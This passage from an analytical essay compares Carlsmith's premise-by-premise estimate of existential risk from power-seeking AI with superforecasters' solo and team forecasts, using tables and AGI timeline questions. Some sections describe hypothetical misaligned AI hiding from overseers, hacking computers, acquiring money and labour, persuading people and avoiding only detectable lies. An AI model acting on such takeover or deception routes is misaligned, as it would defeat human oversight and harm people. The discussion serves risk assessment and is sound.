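| AI Expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 20% | 0.2% |
| AI Expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.04% |
| AI Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% |
| AI Expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% |
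| AI Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| AI Expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 98% | 5% |
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | less than 1% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 0.2% |
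| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 12% |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | none | 5% | less than 0.5% | less than 0.5%, or 5% | well below 0.5% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | 20%, or around 0% |
| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% |
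| **Median** | **67.5%** | **85%** | **50%** | **30%** | **13.5%** | **76.5%** | **0.3%** |

The published median overall estimate was 0.3%, but individual estimates varied widely. Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a single number for the total, 13 put it below 1% and five put it at 5% or more. Those five account for nearly all of the mean, which is about 2.6%, roughly nine times the published median. The median is a fair description of a typical superforecaster's view, but someone who gave each forecaster an equal chance of being right should use the mean, which is much closer to Carlsmith's 5%.

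The median for Catastrophe is even less typical of individual answers. Nine people gave 95% or more and seven gave 20% or less, not counting Non-expert 8, who was also very low. Only two answers, 75% and 78%, are close to the published median of 76.5%. AI Expert 1 gave 0.1%, which, taken literally, means they were nearly certain that permanently disempowering almost everyone would not be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would be one is a question about what makes a future valuable, and a good forecasting record does little to settle it.

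The high-impact failures premise has the widest range of probabilities, from 0.001% to 100%, even though it is one of the more concrete ones, with a dollar threshold and a deadline. Seven of the 21 superforecasters put it below 10% and six put it at 50% or more, although all were supposed to assume the earlier premises were true.

### Where the forecasters expected the argument to fail

Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain little of the superforecasters' optimism. Dividing each superforecaster's overall estimate by their probability for Timelines gives the risk they assign if APS systems become feasible. The median is about 0.8%, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith and 10% for the invited reviewers. A few superforecasters did rely on APS systems arriving late, notably Non-expert 2, who put Timelines at 5%, but even that forecaster's total implies only a 2% risk if APS systems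 become feasible.

The superforecasters' optimism comes from their probabilities for the last three premises. As a group, they were no more sceptical than Carlsmith about the first three. Multiplying each forecaster's probabilities for those three gives a median of about 21%, and Carlsmith's probabilities also give 21%. The close match is partly luck, because the median falls between the middle two of the 20 forecasters, who are at 14% and 27%.

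They differed on what would happen next. The forecasters' median product of the last three figures is about 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The highest of the 20 forecasters was AI Expert 3, at just under 21%, followed by Non-expert 6 at just under 20%. These calculations leave out Non-expert 8, who gave no figure for Alignment difficulty but whose other answers would put them near the bottom.

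The disempowerment premise lowered the totals the most. Each total is the product of six probabilities, so the smallest one reduces it by the largest proportion, wherever it comes in the sequence. Disempowerment was lowest or tied for lowest for 13 of the 21 forecasters. The high-impact failures premise was lowest or tied for lowest for five, all of them AI experts.

Someone can think a permanent loss of control is very unlikely and still see a sizeable chance of serious harm. AI Expert 1's overall estimate is about one in 11 million, but their first four figures multiply to a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Six of the 20 forecasters with complete figures put that chance at 10% or more, although the median was below 3%. Several of the people least worried about existential catastrophe would therefore have good reason to support work on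 AI safety.

### AI experts and generalists

The medians for the two groups, calculated from the spreadsheet, differ most on Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Catastrophe.

| Group | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI experts | 75% | 89.5% | 65% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 20% | 0.15% |
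| 11 generalists | 60% | 82% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 96.5% | 0.35% |

The AI experts thought it more likely than the generalists did that dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones, but less likely that such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. The median product of the first three premises is about 35% for the experts and 7% for the generalists. For the last three, it is about 0.3% for the experts and 6% for the generalists. The two groups therefore reached similarly low overall probabilities despite disagreeing about individual premises.

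Superforecasters who described themselves as AI experts were more pessimistic about the technical problem than the others, but their median total was slightly lower. This counts against the explanation that the superforecasters' totals were low because they knew too little about AI to be worried. The evidence is limited, however, because the expertise was self-reported, and those who claimed it may not have worked on AI, let alone on alignment.

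The groups are also very small. If AI Expert 4 had given High-impact failures 40% instead of 7%, the experts' median would have risen from 13.5% to 25%. Under a standard rank test, if the expert and non-expert labels were assigned at random, gaps at least this large would appear about one time in 100 for Catastrophe, one in 25 for Alignment difficulty and one in 14 for High-impact failures. Including Non-expert 8's low answer on Catastrophe changes the figure for that premise to about one in 30. With six premises to compare, one or two gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The difference on Catastrophe is the most likely to be real, but knowledge of AI should matter least for that premise.

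Neither group was close to agreement. The AI experts gave both the highest clear overall estimate, 15%, and the three lowest, so knowing that a superforecaster belonged to this group would barely help in guessing their estimate.

### Three forecasters

Three individual sets of answers show how differently superforecasters could read the same argument. The table follows the running product for each.

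| After this premise | AI Expert 3 | AI Expert 8 | Non-expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 90% | 35% | 85% |
| Incentives | 54% | 35% | 81% |
| Alignment difficulty | 38% | 35% | 81% |
| High-impact failures | 11% | 0.00035% | 81% |
| Disempowerment | 7.9% | 0.0000035% | 16% |
| Catastrophe | 7.8% | 0.0000018% | 16% |
| Stated overall estimate | 7.7% | 0.000002% | 12% |

AI Expert 3's optimism comes mainly from two premises. Incentives accounts for 36 of the 92 points of safety, because this forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that people would lack strong reasons to build APS systems. High-impact failures accounts for another 26. Replacing these two estimates with Carlsmith's, and keeping the other four, would raise the forecaster's total to about 22%. AI Expert 3 was more hopeful than Carlsmith about avoiding a trillion dollars of damage, but thought that such damage would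 lead to existential catastrophe with a probability of about 69%, far above the 38% implied by Carlsmith's figures.

AI Expert 8 was certain that, if APS systems became feasible, there would be strong incentives to build them and safe ones would be much harder to build, but gave only a one in 100,000 chance that such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. That figure alone reduces the running product from 35% to almost nothing, and the final total is millionths of a percent. Replacing it with the group's median of 30% would multiply the total by 30,000, but the result would still be only about 0.05%, because AI Expert 8 also gave Disempowerment just 1%.

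Non-expert 6 agreed with AI Expert 8 that alignment was certain to be difficult, but took the opposite view of the consequences. This forecaster gave High-impact failures 100%, which implies an 81% chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Almost all the further reduction in the probability of catastrophe comes from Disempowerment, at 20%. Raising that to Carlsmith's 40% would double the product from 16% to 32%. The stated total of 12% would look fairly moderate in a list of estimates of existential risk, but this forecaster expected a very costly failure and thought people would probably keep control afterwards.

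Four of the 21 superforecasters gave 100% to at least one premise, which is a strange answer to a question like this. They may have just meant "very likely", and 95% would give nearly the same product. Probabilities close to zero need more care, because the difference between 0.001% and 1% changes the product by a factor of a thousand, and few people have practice in telling such small probabilities apart.

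### Undisclosed reviews and corrected answers

Seventeen of the 21 written reviews are public. The spreadsheet marks four as withheld at the forecasters' request, while Good Judgment's project page lists three. Four is almost certainly right, because the published reviews are numbered 1 to 17.

The four unpublished reviews are all by AI experts (numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8), while all 11 generalists published theirs. Readers cannot check why AI Expert 3 was so pessimistic about recovery, or how AI Expert 8 arrived at one in 100,000. Explanations would be most useful from the five AI experts who put High-impact failures below 10%, but three of them did not publish their reviews.

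By October 2023, the arguments Carlsmith had read in the reviews had done little to change his mind. But he allowed that he and the superforecasters might disagree less about which considerations matter than about how much weight each deserves, and that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in that weighing. If so, a reviewer could have better judgement than Carlsmith without telling him anything new. An outsider would also struggle to tell that reviewer from one who had weighed the same points badly.

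After discussing it with Good Judgment, Carlsmith made two changes to the data the company had sent him. AI Expert 10 had supplied the double set of forecasts, which was distorting the medians, so he averaged each pair. This gives the forecaster one row like everyone else, but hides how much the answers depended on the definition of strategic awareness. The averaged row may not represent either view the forecaster held.

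The other change was to Non-expert 8's answers. Good Judgment had entered several of them as 0.01%, but Carlsmith thought the written review supported less exact answers, so he replaced them with "no answer", "less than 0.5%", "less than 0.5%, or 5%" and "well below 0.5%". The spreadsheet leaves text out of its medians, so this removed a very low set of answers from the calculation. Counting them as low numbers would reduce the median for Disempowerment from 13.5% to 12% and for Catastrophe from 76.5% to 75%. Neither change affects the overall pattern.

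The overall estimates have more gaps because the spreadsheet cannot count the answers from non-experts 3, 8 and 10. The published median of 0.3% therefore covers 18 people, not 21. It is rounded from 0.25%, the midpoint of the two middle answers, 0.2% and 0.3%. Any reasonable reading of the three uncounted answers leaves the median between 0.2% and 0.4%.

The mean is less stable, mainly because Non-expert 10 answered "20% or around 0%". Counting that answer as zero gives a mean of 2.5%, and counting it as 20% gives about 3.5%. This forecaster's six figures multiply to about 0.0002%, which fits the lower answer. AI Experts 4 and 9 each stated a total far above the product of their own figures, and their two totals account for 20 of the 47 percentage points summed to get the 2.5% mean.

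## The team forecast and the direct questions about AGI

After the 21 superforecasters had individually reviewed Carlsmith's report, Good Judgment put the premises on a private platform where they could see and challenge one another's forecasts and revise their own. Twelve more superforecasters joined them, bringing the team to 33. The team also answered four new questions, three about when AGI would arrive and one about whether losing control of it would end or drastically curtail humanity's future.

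Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round of changes in spring 2023. The company dates its published medians to 6 April, but Carlsmith places the final round in May. Either way, the team had seen OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the solo round.

Discussion can correct mistakes people make when working alone, such as forgetting to assume that the earlier premises are true. But it also lets confident members sway the others, so agreement among 33 people who have read each other's comments is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

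Each team figure is the median of everyone's most recent forecast, including those of people who did not return in the spring. For the team, the public spreadsheet lists only these medians. In the solo round, a few high estimates pulled the mean overall estimate up to roughly nine times the median. Without individual answers, readers can't tell whether a few estimates were still that far above the rest in the team forecast.

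### Changes between the rounds

The table compares the medians from the two rounds. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Question | Solo round | Team round | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | +12.5 |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | +5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | −8.5 |
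| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | −36.5 |
| Overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% | +0.7 |

The medians for the first three premises rose and those for the last three fell, with Disempowerment down almost two-thirds and Catastrophe nearly half. The median overall estimate more than tripled, although a forecaster whose six probabilities had changed in the same proportions as the medians would have ended with about a quarter of their earlier overall estimate.

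This can happen because a median is the middle answer, and a different person may be in the middle on each question. How far it moves also depends on how the answers are spread. Few people in the solo round gave Catastrophe a middling probability, so its median could drop a long way if a few people lowered their answers. Three of the original 21 could have brought it down to 40% by lowering their answers to 40%, and two could have brought the Disempowerment median down to 5% by lowering theirs to 5%. But at least six would have had to raise their overall estimates from below 1% to bring that median up to 1%. The smallest change in the table may therefore reflect more people changing their answers than the largest.

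The 12 newcomers could also explain the change in the median total, even if none of the original forecasters changed their answers. Five of the original forecasters had already put the total at 5% or more. If every newcomer gave at least 1%, those 17 people would be a majority of the 33, and the median could be 1%. Similarly, nine newcomers at 40% or below could explain the drop in Catastrophe, and eight at 5% or below could explain the drop in Disempowerment.

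The newcomers are much less likely to explain all three changes at once. At least five of them would have had to give Disempowerment 5% or less and Catastrophe 40% or less, and still put the total at 1% or more. Those answers are consistent only if each of these people also thought misaligned AI was at least 50% likely to do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Only one of the original forecasters, Non-expert 6, had given figures that implied this. More likely, some of the original group changed their minds, or several people on the team stated totals well above the product of their own figures, as AI Experts 4 and 9 had done in the solo round.

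The medians alone don't show how much of the movement came from persuasion. Even both sets of answers from the original 21 forecasters wouldn't show whether a forecaster had responded to a colleague's argument or to GPT-4. The new models are an obvious possible reason for the rise in Timelines, but they explain less well why people became less worried about Disempowerment.

Some of the changes may have come from agreeing on what the premises meant. Garfinkel had told Open Philanthropy that he was unsure which outcomes counted as permanent disempowerment. His example was Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to dominate the world. He could see a case both for and against saying that humanity had lost power there. Carlsmith replied that the answer depended on whether the emulations were human and on how far people had intended the change. He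 also counted futures as permanent disempowerment if nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources to pursue their own ends.

If the team had adopted this broad reading, Disempowerment should have gone up, because more futures would qualify, and Catastrophe should have gone down, because the added futures would be milder. A narrow reading, limited to extermination or imprisonment, should have done the opposite. Both medians fell, so a new understanding of "disempowerment" cannot be the whole explanation. A stricter idea of existential catastrophe, for instance that only extinction qualifies, could have separately lowered the Catastrophe median.

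Rounding could also have raised the overall estimate. All the team's published figures are whole percentages, while some solo answers were as small as millionths of a percent. If the platform accepted only whole numbers, a forecaster who believed the risk was 0.3% had to enter 0% or 1%. If enough people chose 1%, the median would have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

### The four direct questions

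The questions about AGI closely resemble those in a contest that the FTX Future Fund announced in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, published his probabilities and invited people to change them. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of the figures past a set threshold, and up to $1.5 million for larger shifts. It also planned to have superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment review some of the entries to check its own fairness. The fund had also started the Good Judgment project, so the team's questions probably came from the contest.

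| Question | Team median | Beckstead's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2043? | 12% | 20% |
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2070? | 40% | – |
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2100? | 60% | 60% |
| If AGI exists by 2070, will loss of control of it cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200? | 6% | 15%, with no end date |

The team agreed with Beckstead on the probability of AGI by 2100 but expected it to arrive later in the century. By its medians, there is a 28% chance that AGI arrives between 2043 and 2070, a 20% chance that it arrives between 2070 and 2100, and a 40% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

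On the risk from AGI, the team's 6% was less than half of Beckstead's 15%, which he had based partly on Carlsmith's report. He found the report's probabilities reasonable, though he thought the total perhaps somewhat low. The team's forecast was also just below the 7% threshold for a prize, a level he said would significantly alter the fund's thinking about AI. The fund had collapsed by the time the team finished, so the forecast could not redirect its grants.

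AGI here means software that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The contest's version of this definition allowed different programs to do different jobs. The standard is still very demanding, because a single job that software cannot do rules AGI out. The price limit is the same for a surgeon as for a cleaner, so software that could do a cleaner's work for $20 an hour would meet it even in countries where nobody would pay that much for cleaning.

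Beckstead's contest also had a looser test for AGI. AI systems could meet it by transforming the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, even if people still did some jobs, such as giving emotional support. A forecaster who applied this test should give AGI a higher probability than one who required software to master every occupation.

### Why APS systems seemed twice as likely as AGI

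The team gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith pointed out that these answers are technically compatible, because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether the differences justify such a large gap.

APS systems should certainly be more likely than software that could do every job, because they only need to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Software that could do every job would have to run companies and plan military campaigns, so it would almost certainly include APS systems.

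The APS question also requires only that such systems be possible and affordable to build by 2070, whereas the AGI question requires that AGI exist by then. People might be able to build advanced systems but choose not to. However, the team put Incentives at 90%, so futures in which APS systems are feasible but incentives are weak account for only about 8 of the 40 points. Governments could also ban such systems despite strong incentives, which might account for a few more.

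Most of the gap must therefore come from futures in which machines surpass the best humans at some powerful tasks but still cannot do every job. The team's forecast for 2100 indicates how long that situation would have to last. If AGI always arrived exactly 30 years after APS systems became feasible, the chance of APS systems by 2070 would equal the chance of AGI by 2100, which the team put at 60%. For the chance of APS systems by 2070 to be 80%, the delay would have to be longer than 30 years, or AGI would have to never arrive in many futures.

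A delay of that length is possible, because robots might remain clumsy or expensive, and the first APS systems might excel at persuasion or hacking without being much use in a laboratory. Such a delay is harder to believe if APS systems are better than the best human scientists and engineers, because people could have them work for decades on automating the remaining jobs. Someone who accepts both of the team's figures has to think either that this work would go slowly or that a few jobs could not be automated almost indefinitely. The second view is easier to defend if the definition really requires every job to be automated.

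The wording of the questions may also explain part of the gap. In the expert survey Carlsmith cited, the median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30%, but for the full automation of labour it was no more than 10%. People seem to give much lower probabilities when they think about whole occupations than when they think about tasks. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems refers to tasks, while the definition of AGI refers to jobs. If the superforecasters were similarly inconsistent, some of the 40-point gap reflects the wording rather than their beliefs about the order in which technologies will arrive.

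Later surveys and contests no longer require AGI to be able to do every job. For its successor to the Future Fund's contest, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. Under this definition, a single occupation that AI can't do doesn't rule out AGI, and AGI is closer to Carlsmith's APS systems.

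In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median year of 2047. The team's earlier figure was 60%, but we can't use the difference to measure how far superforecasters have changed their minds since 2023, because the questions differ. The newer question leaves out mainly physical occupations and depends on whether most of a panel of forecasters agree that AGI has arrived.

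### The risk by 2070 and by 2200

The team gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance that losing control of it will end or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives roughly a 2.4% chance of both events, whereas the team's overall estimate for Carlsmith's six premises was only 1%. The 2.4% is approximate because it combines two medians that may come from different people. If the forecasters who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried about it, the team's average probability of both events would be higher than the product of its average answers.

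The deadlines alone could explain the difference. Most of the team's probability for AGI by 2070 falls after 2043, so in many of those futures people would have had AGI for less than 27 years by the deadline for the six premises. If the entire 1% comes from futures with AGI, the risk given AGI would be 2.5% by 2070, leaving 3.5% for the next 130 years. Someone who expected people to lose control gradually could reasonably hold both views.

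The comparison is less exact because the questions cover different catastrophes. The direct question includes some that the six premises leave out, such as one caused by an accidental release. The 1% includes disasters caused by APS systems that fall short of AGI, but the direct question does not. If such systems account for part of the 1%, a larger share of the risk from AGI must fall after 2070.

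The 2.4% figure also leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, so it is not the team's estimate of the total risk by 2200. The team's medians give a 20% chance that AGI will first appear between 2070 and 2100. If AGI arriving then also carried a 6% risk, the total would rise by 1.2 percentage points to 3.6%, not counting AGI that first arrived between 2100 and 2200.

The team's six separate medians multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of the overall estimate for the same premises and the same year. Deadlines and definitions cannot explain this discrepancy, which depends on how people estimate and combine probabilities.

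The 1% and the 6% also exclude futures in which humans permanently lose power but the forecaster does not consider the result a catastrophe. The team gave Catastrophe only 40%, so a 1% chance of existential catastrophe through the six premises implies a 2.5% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Someone who considers any such loss of control catastrophic should therefore not take the 1% as the team's estimate of the risk that worries them. Someone already convinced that AGI will exist by 2070 should compare their own estimate of the risk with the team's 6%. The 1% and the 2.4% are lower partly because the team was unsure whether such systems would arrive in time.

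## Comparison of the estimates, premise by premise

By spring 2023, there were four sets of estimates for the same six premises. The table shows Carlsmith's estimates and the medians for the other three sets. The last column compares Carlsmith's estimates with the team's.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters, solo round | Superforecasters, team round | Who is higher, and by what factor |
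|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% | Team, 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% | Team, 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% | Team, 1.45 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% | Carlsmith, 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% | Carlsmith, 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% | Carlsmith, 2.4 |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% | Carlsmith, 5 |

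The team was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems, would have strong reasons to, and would find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones, but it thought disaster was much less likely to follow. Some of these gaps probably come from different beliefs about the world, and others from different readings of the premises or, for Catastrophe, different values. The medians alone are not enough to separate these causes, but the wording of the premises and the reviewers' written answers give some indication.

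### Timelines and Incentives

The superforecasters' solo median for Timelines was 2.5 points above Carlsmith's figure. It rose 12.5 points in the team round, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and the team may therefore reflect what people knew when they answered.

People who give similar figures for 2070 can disagree widely about earlier dates. Kokotajlo gave Timelines 77%, 12 points more than Carlsmith. According to the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at 50% and Carlsmith put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference mattered little for practical decisions. Carlsmith thought it could matter, especially if early arrival makes the risk much higher. The arrival date also affects the later premises, which share the 2070 deadline. APS systems that arrive in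 2030 have 40 years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, while those that arrive in 2065 have five. A difference in expected arrival dates alone could lead two people who both give Timelines 80% to give very different figures for Disempowerment.

Readers also disagreed about what an APS system is. The team thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI to arrive by 2070, while Aschenbrenner expected them to arrive later than other very capable AI. He thought strategic awareness would require long-range planning, which is much harder to build than a human-level language model, and he gave the Timelines premise a probability of 25%.

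Garfinkel questioned whether a loose network of thousands of separate machine-learning models should count as one system, and suggested a definition that would exclude it. Carlsmith was reluctant to exclude such networks because he did not want readers to conclude that modular AI would have none of the problems he described. Anyone who does exclude them has a reason to assign Timelines a lower probability.

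The four sets of estimates differ least on Incentives, though the team gave the premise a 10% chance of being false, half of Carlsmith's 20%. Whether systems without planning and strategic awareness could do most of the valuable work is a factual question, but the premise also depends on what counts as a "strong" incentive, which is not defined. A ten-point difference is too small to show that the two sides disagreed about the factual question.

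### Alignment difficulty

Carlsmith gave the lowest of the four figures for Alignment difficulty. The reviewers' median and the team's are almost identical, and both are over 1.4 times his. Most of the people who gave a figure after reading his long report on the danger of misaligned AI thought this premise more likely than he did.

The wording of the premise could explain much of this gap, so it does not necessarily mean that they thought alignment would be harder. The premise covers only how hard it is to achieve practical PS-alignment compared with building misaligned systems that people would still want to deploy. A forecaster who thought only about whether alignment would be difficult would probably give a higher figure.

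Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% but meant something different by it, because he assigned the vast majority of it to systems that were only "subtly misaligned". Their disagreement therefore showed only in their estimates for Disempowerment and Catastrophe, where Aschenbrenner's were about half of Carlsmith's.

Other disagreements would remain even with better wording, such as the factual one between Garfinkel and Carlsmith over how very capable systems would behave. Garfinkel, who gave 15%, described a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally considers going to the gym. This person plans and has strategic awareness but doesn't try to seize power. Carlsmith replied that the relevant case was a couch potato who could also outperform humans at science, hacking and political strategy, though he conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes.

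### High-impact failures

High-impact failures is the first premise on which the superforecasters fall below Carlsmith. His 65% is 2.6 times the team's 25%. The reviewers' median is also 65%, but only because the middle answer is from Aschenbrenner, who had accepted Carlsmith's number. Without him, the median would be 71.5%, still closer to Carlsmith's estimate than to the team's. Eight of the 11 reviewers who answered gave 50% or more, compared with six of the 21 superforecasters in the solo round.

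This premise has a dollar threshold and a deadline, so it leaves less to interpretation than most of the others. The estimates therefore probably differ mainly because of disagreement about facts, especially whether people would learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. Carlsmith thought people might recognise the problem but be unable to solve it, or might hide it with a superficial repair. For example, penalising a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts to gain power would fail, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying fault remained. Someone who gives the premise 25% thinks there is a 75% chance that people would avoid a trillion dollars of damage despite these difficulties.

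Forecasters may still have imagined different kinds of damage. The trillion dollars can build up over decades. For scale, Carlsmith cited an estimate that covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Anyone who pictured a single trillion-dollar disaster would have given too low a probability. Forecasters who included ordinary software faults, or crimes that people commit with AI, would have given too high a probability, because only damage from misaligned power-seeking counts.

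People may also have counted the same doubt under different premises. The Alignment difficulty premise depends partly on whether dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy, and the High-impact failures premise depends partly on whether anyone deploys them. A forecaster who expected people to reject such systems could have lowered either probability. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 26% for Carlsmith and 14.5% for the team, which reduces the gap from a factor of 2.6 to 1.8.

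### Disempowerment

The widest gap in the table is on Disempowerment, where Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the team's 5%. The superforecasters' median in the earlier solo round was 13.5%, about a third of Carlsmith's figure. The invited reviewers' median was higher than his, at 50%. Seven of the 11 reviewers who gave a separate figure put it at 50% or more, compared with two of the 21 superforecasters in the solo round.

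Everyone was supposed to assume that misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, then judge whether it would go on to take permanent control. Carlsmith did not think taking control would be easy. A misaligned system might have to hide from people looking for it, break into computers whose defences had also improved, and obtain money, labour or control of factories. Developing new technology could require laboratories and slow physical experiments, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Frightening failures could also lead to bans, and people have held back from some technologies before, such as human cloning.

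On the other hand, a system might pay or persuade people to work for it, and copies of it might coordinate far better than human groups do. Most of the gap between 40% and 5% probably comes from factual disagreement about how much weight these considerations deserve.

Forecasters may also have had different routes to disempowerment in mind. Carlsmith thought rapid progress would leave less time to correct mistakes, but he did not think a takeover required rapid progress or one system far ahead of the rest. Someone who thinks only a sudden leap by a single system could defeat humanity will give a much lower figure.

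The premise is strict, because it requires nearly everyone to have permanently lost power by 2070. Carlsmith described futures in which people cannot dislodge misaligned systems and end up sharing power with them. He thought this would probably be dire and might not last, but it does not meet the premise while people keep some of their power. Neither does a takeover that is still incomplete in 2070. But Carlsmith gave 40% under this same definition, so its strictness can explain the gap only if the superforecasters interpreted it more strictly than he did. A difference in interpretation seems very unlikely to account for a factor of eight.

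### Catastrophe

Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe is about 2.4 times the team's 40%. Much of this gap probably comes from different views about ethics. When Carlsmith published the superforecasters' results, he cited the philosophical nature of this premise as another reason not to defer to them.

Carlsmith loosely followed the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but invited readers to substitute their own. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, so someone who thought the AI systems were moral agents could argue that humanity's potential had survived the AI takeover.

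It is also unclear how to measure potential. If it means the best future that remains possible, a takeover might not reduce it, since the AI systems could in principle create a wonderful world, even if that was unlikely. If it means the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith left this problem unresolved.

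Factual beliefs also matter here, because a future under AI control might be better if the systems were conscious and enjoyed their lives, or if they shared some human aims. A forecaster has to predict what the systems would be like and then judge how good that future would be.

Disempowerment and Catastrophe can overlap, as they did in Aschenbrenner's answers. If many superforecasters' answers overlapped too, comparing the premises separately could be misleading. But the disagreement remains when the two probabilities are multiplied. The product is 38% for Carlsmith, 42.5% for the reviewers, 10% for the solo round and 2% for the team, so Carlsmith's is 19 times the team's.

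### Running products

Multiplying the figures in each column, one premise at a time, shows where the four sets separate.

| After this premise | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers | Solo round | Team round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 52% | 56% | 57.4% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 20.8% | 32.2% | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 20.9% | 8.6% | 10.4% |
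| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The product of the team's probabilities for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, but the products are close once the fourth premise is included. Carlsmith's figures then imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the team's imply 10.4%. The implied chances of permanent disempowerment differ tenfold, at 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the team.

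Both the agreement and the tenfold gap come from multiplying medians, and the result can differ from a typical forecaster's own answer. Multiplying the solo medians gives an 8.6% chance of trillion-dollar damage, but when each forecaster's own probabilities are multiplied first, the median result is below 3%. The typical member of the team may likewise have put this chance well below 10.4%. The disempowerment gap may be smaller than it appears, because the team's overall estimate implies a 2.5% chance, a little under half of Carlsmith's 5.4%.

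The table also shows which premise fails first in the futures without a catastrophe. For Carlsmith, 35 of every 100 futures are safe because APS systems do not become feasible in time, compared with 20 for the team. Alignment difficulty accounts for about 30 in both cases. The largest difference is at High-impact failures, which accounts for 7 of Carlsmith's futures and 31 of the team's. In those 31, dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and attractive enough to deploy, but they never do a trillion dollars of damage. Disempowerment accounts for 8 of Carlsmith's futures and 10 of the team's. The team's low probability for that premise greatly reduces the final probability, but it applies only to the roughly 10 futures in which all the earlier premises hold.

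### The 25-fold gap

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1% and the team's to 0.21%, so his product is about 25 times as large. The gap between their overall estimates is only fivefold, because the team's is well above the product of its medians. The 25-fold gap breaks down as follows:

(2.6 × 8 × 2.375) ÷ (1.231 × 1.125 × 1.45) = 49.4 ÷ 2.01 ≈ 25

The team's estimates for the first three premises make its product twice as high as Carlsmith's. Its estimates for High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe then make the product about 49 times lower, which is equivalent to halving it 5.6 times. Disempowerment accounts for three of those halvings, High-impact failures for about 1.4 and Catastrophe for about 1.2.

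Another way to see how much depends on each premise is to exchange one figure at a time.

| Premise exchanged | Carlsmith's product with the team's figure | Team's product with Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.21% |
| Timelines | 6.3% | 0.17% |
| Incentives | 5.8% | 0.19% |
| Alignment difficulty | 7.4% | 0.14% |
| High-impact failures | 2.0% | 0.54% |
| Disempowerment | 0.6% | 1.7% |
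| Catastrophe | 2.2% | 0.50% |

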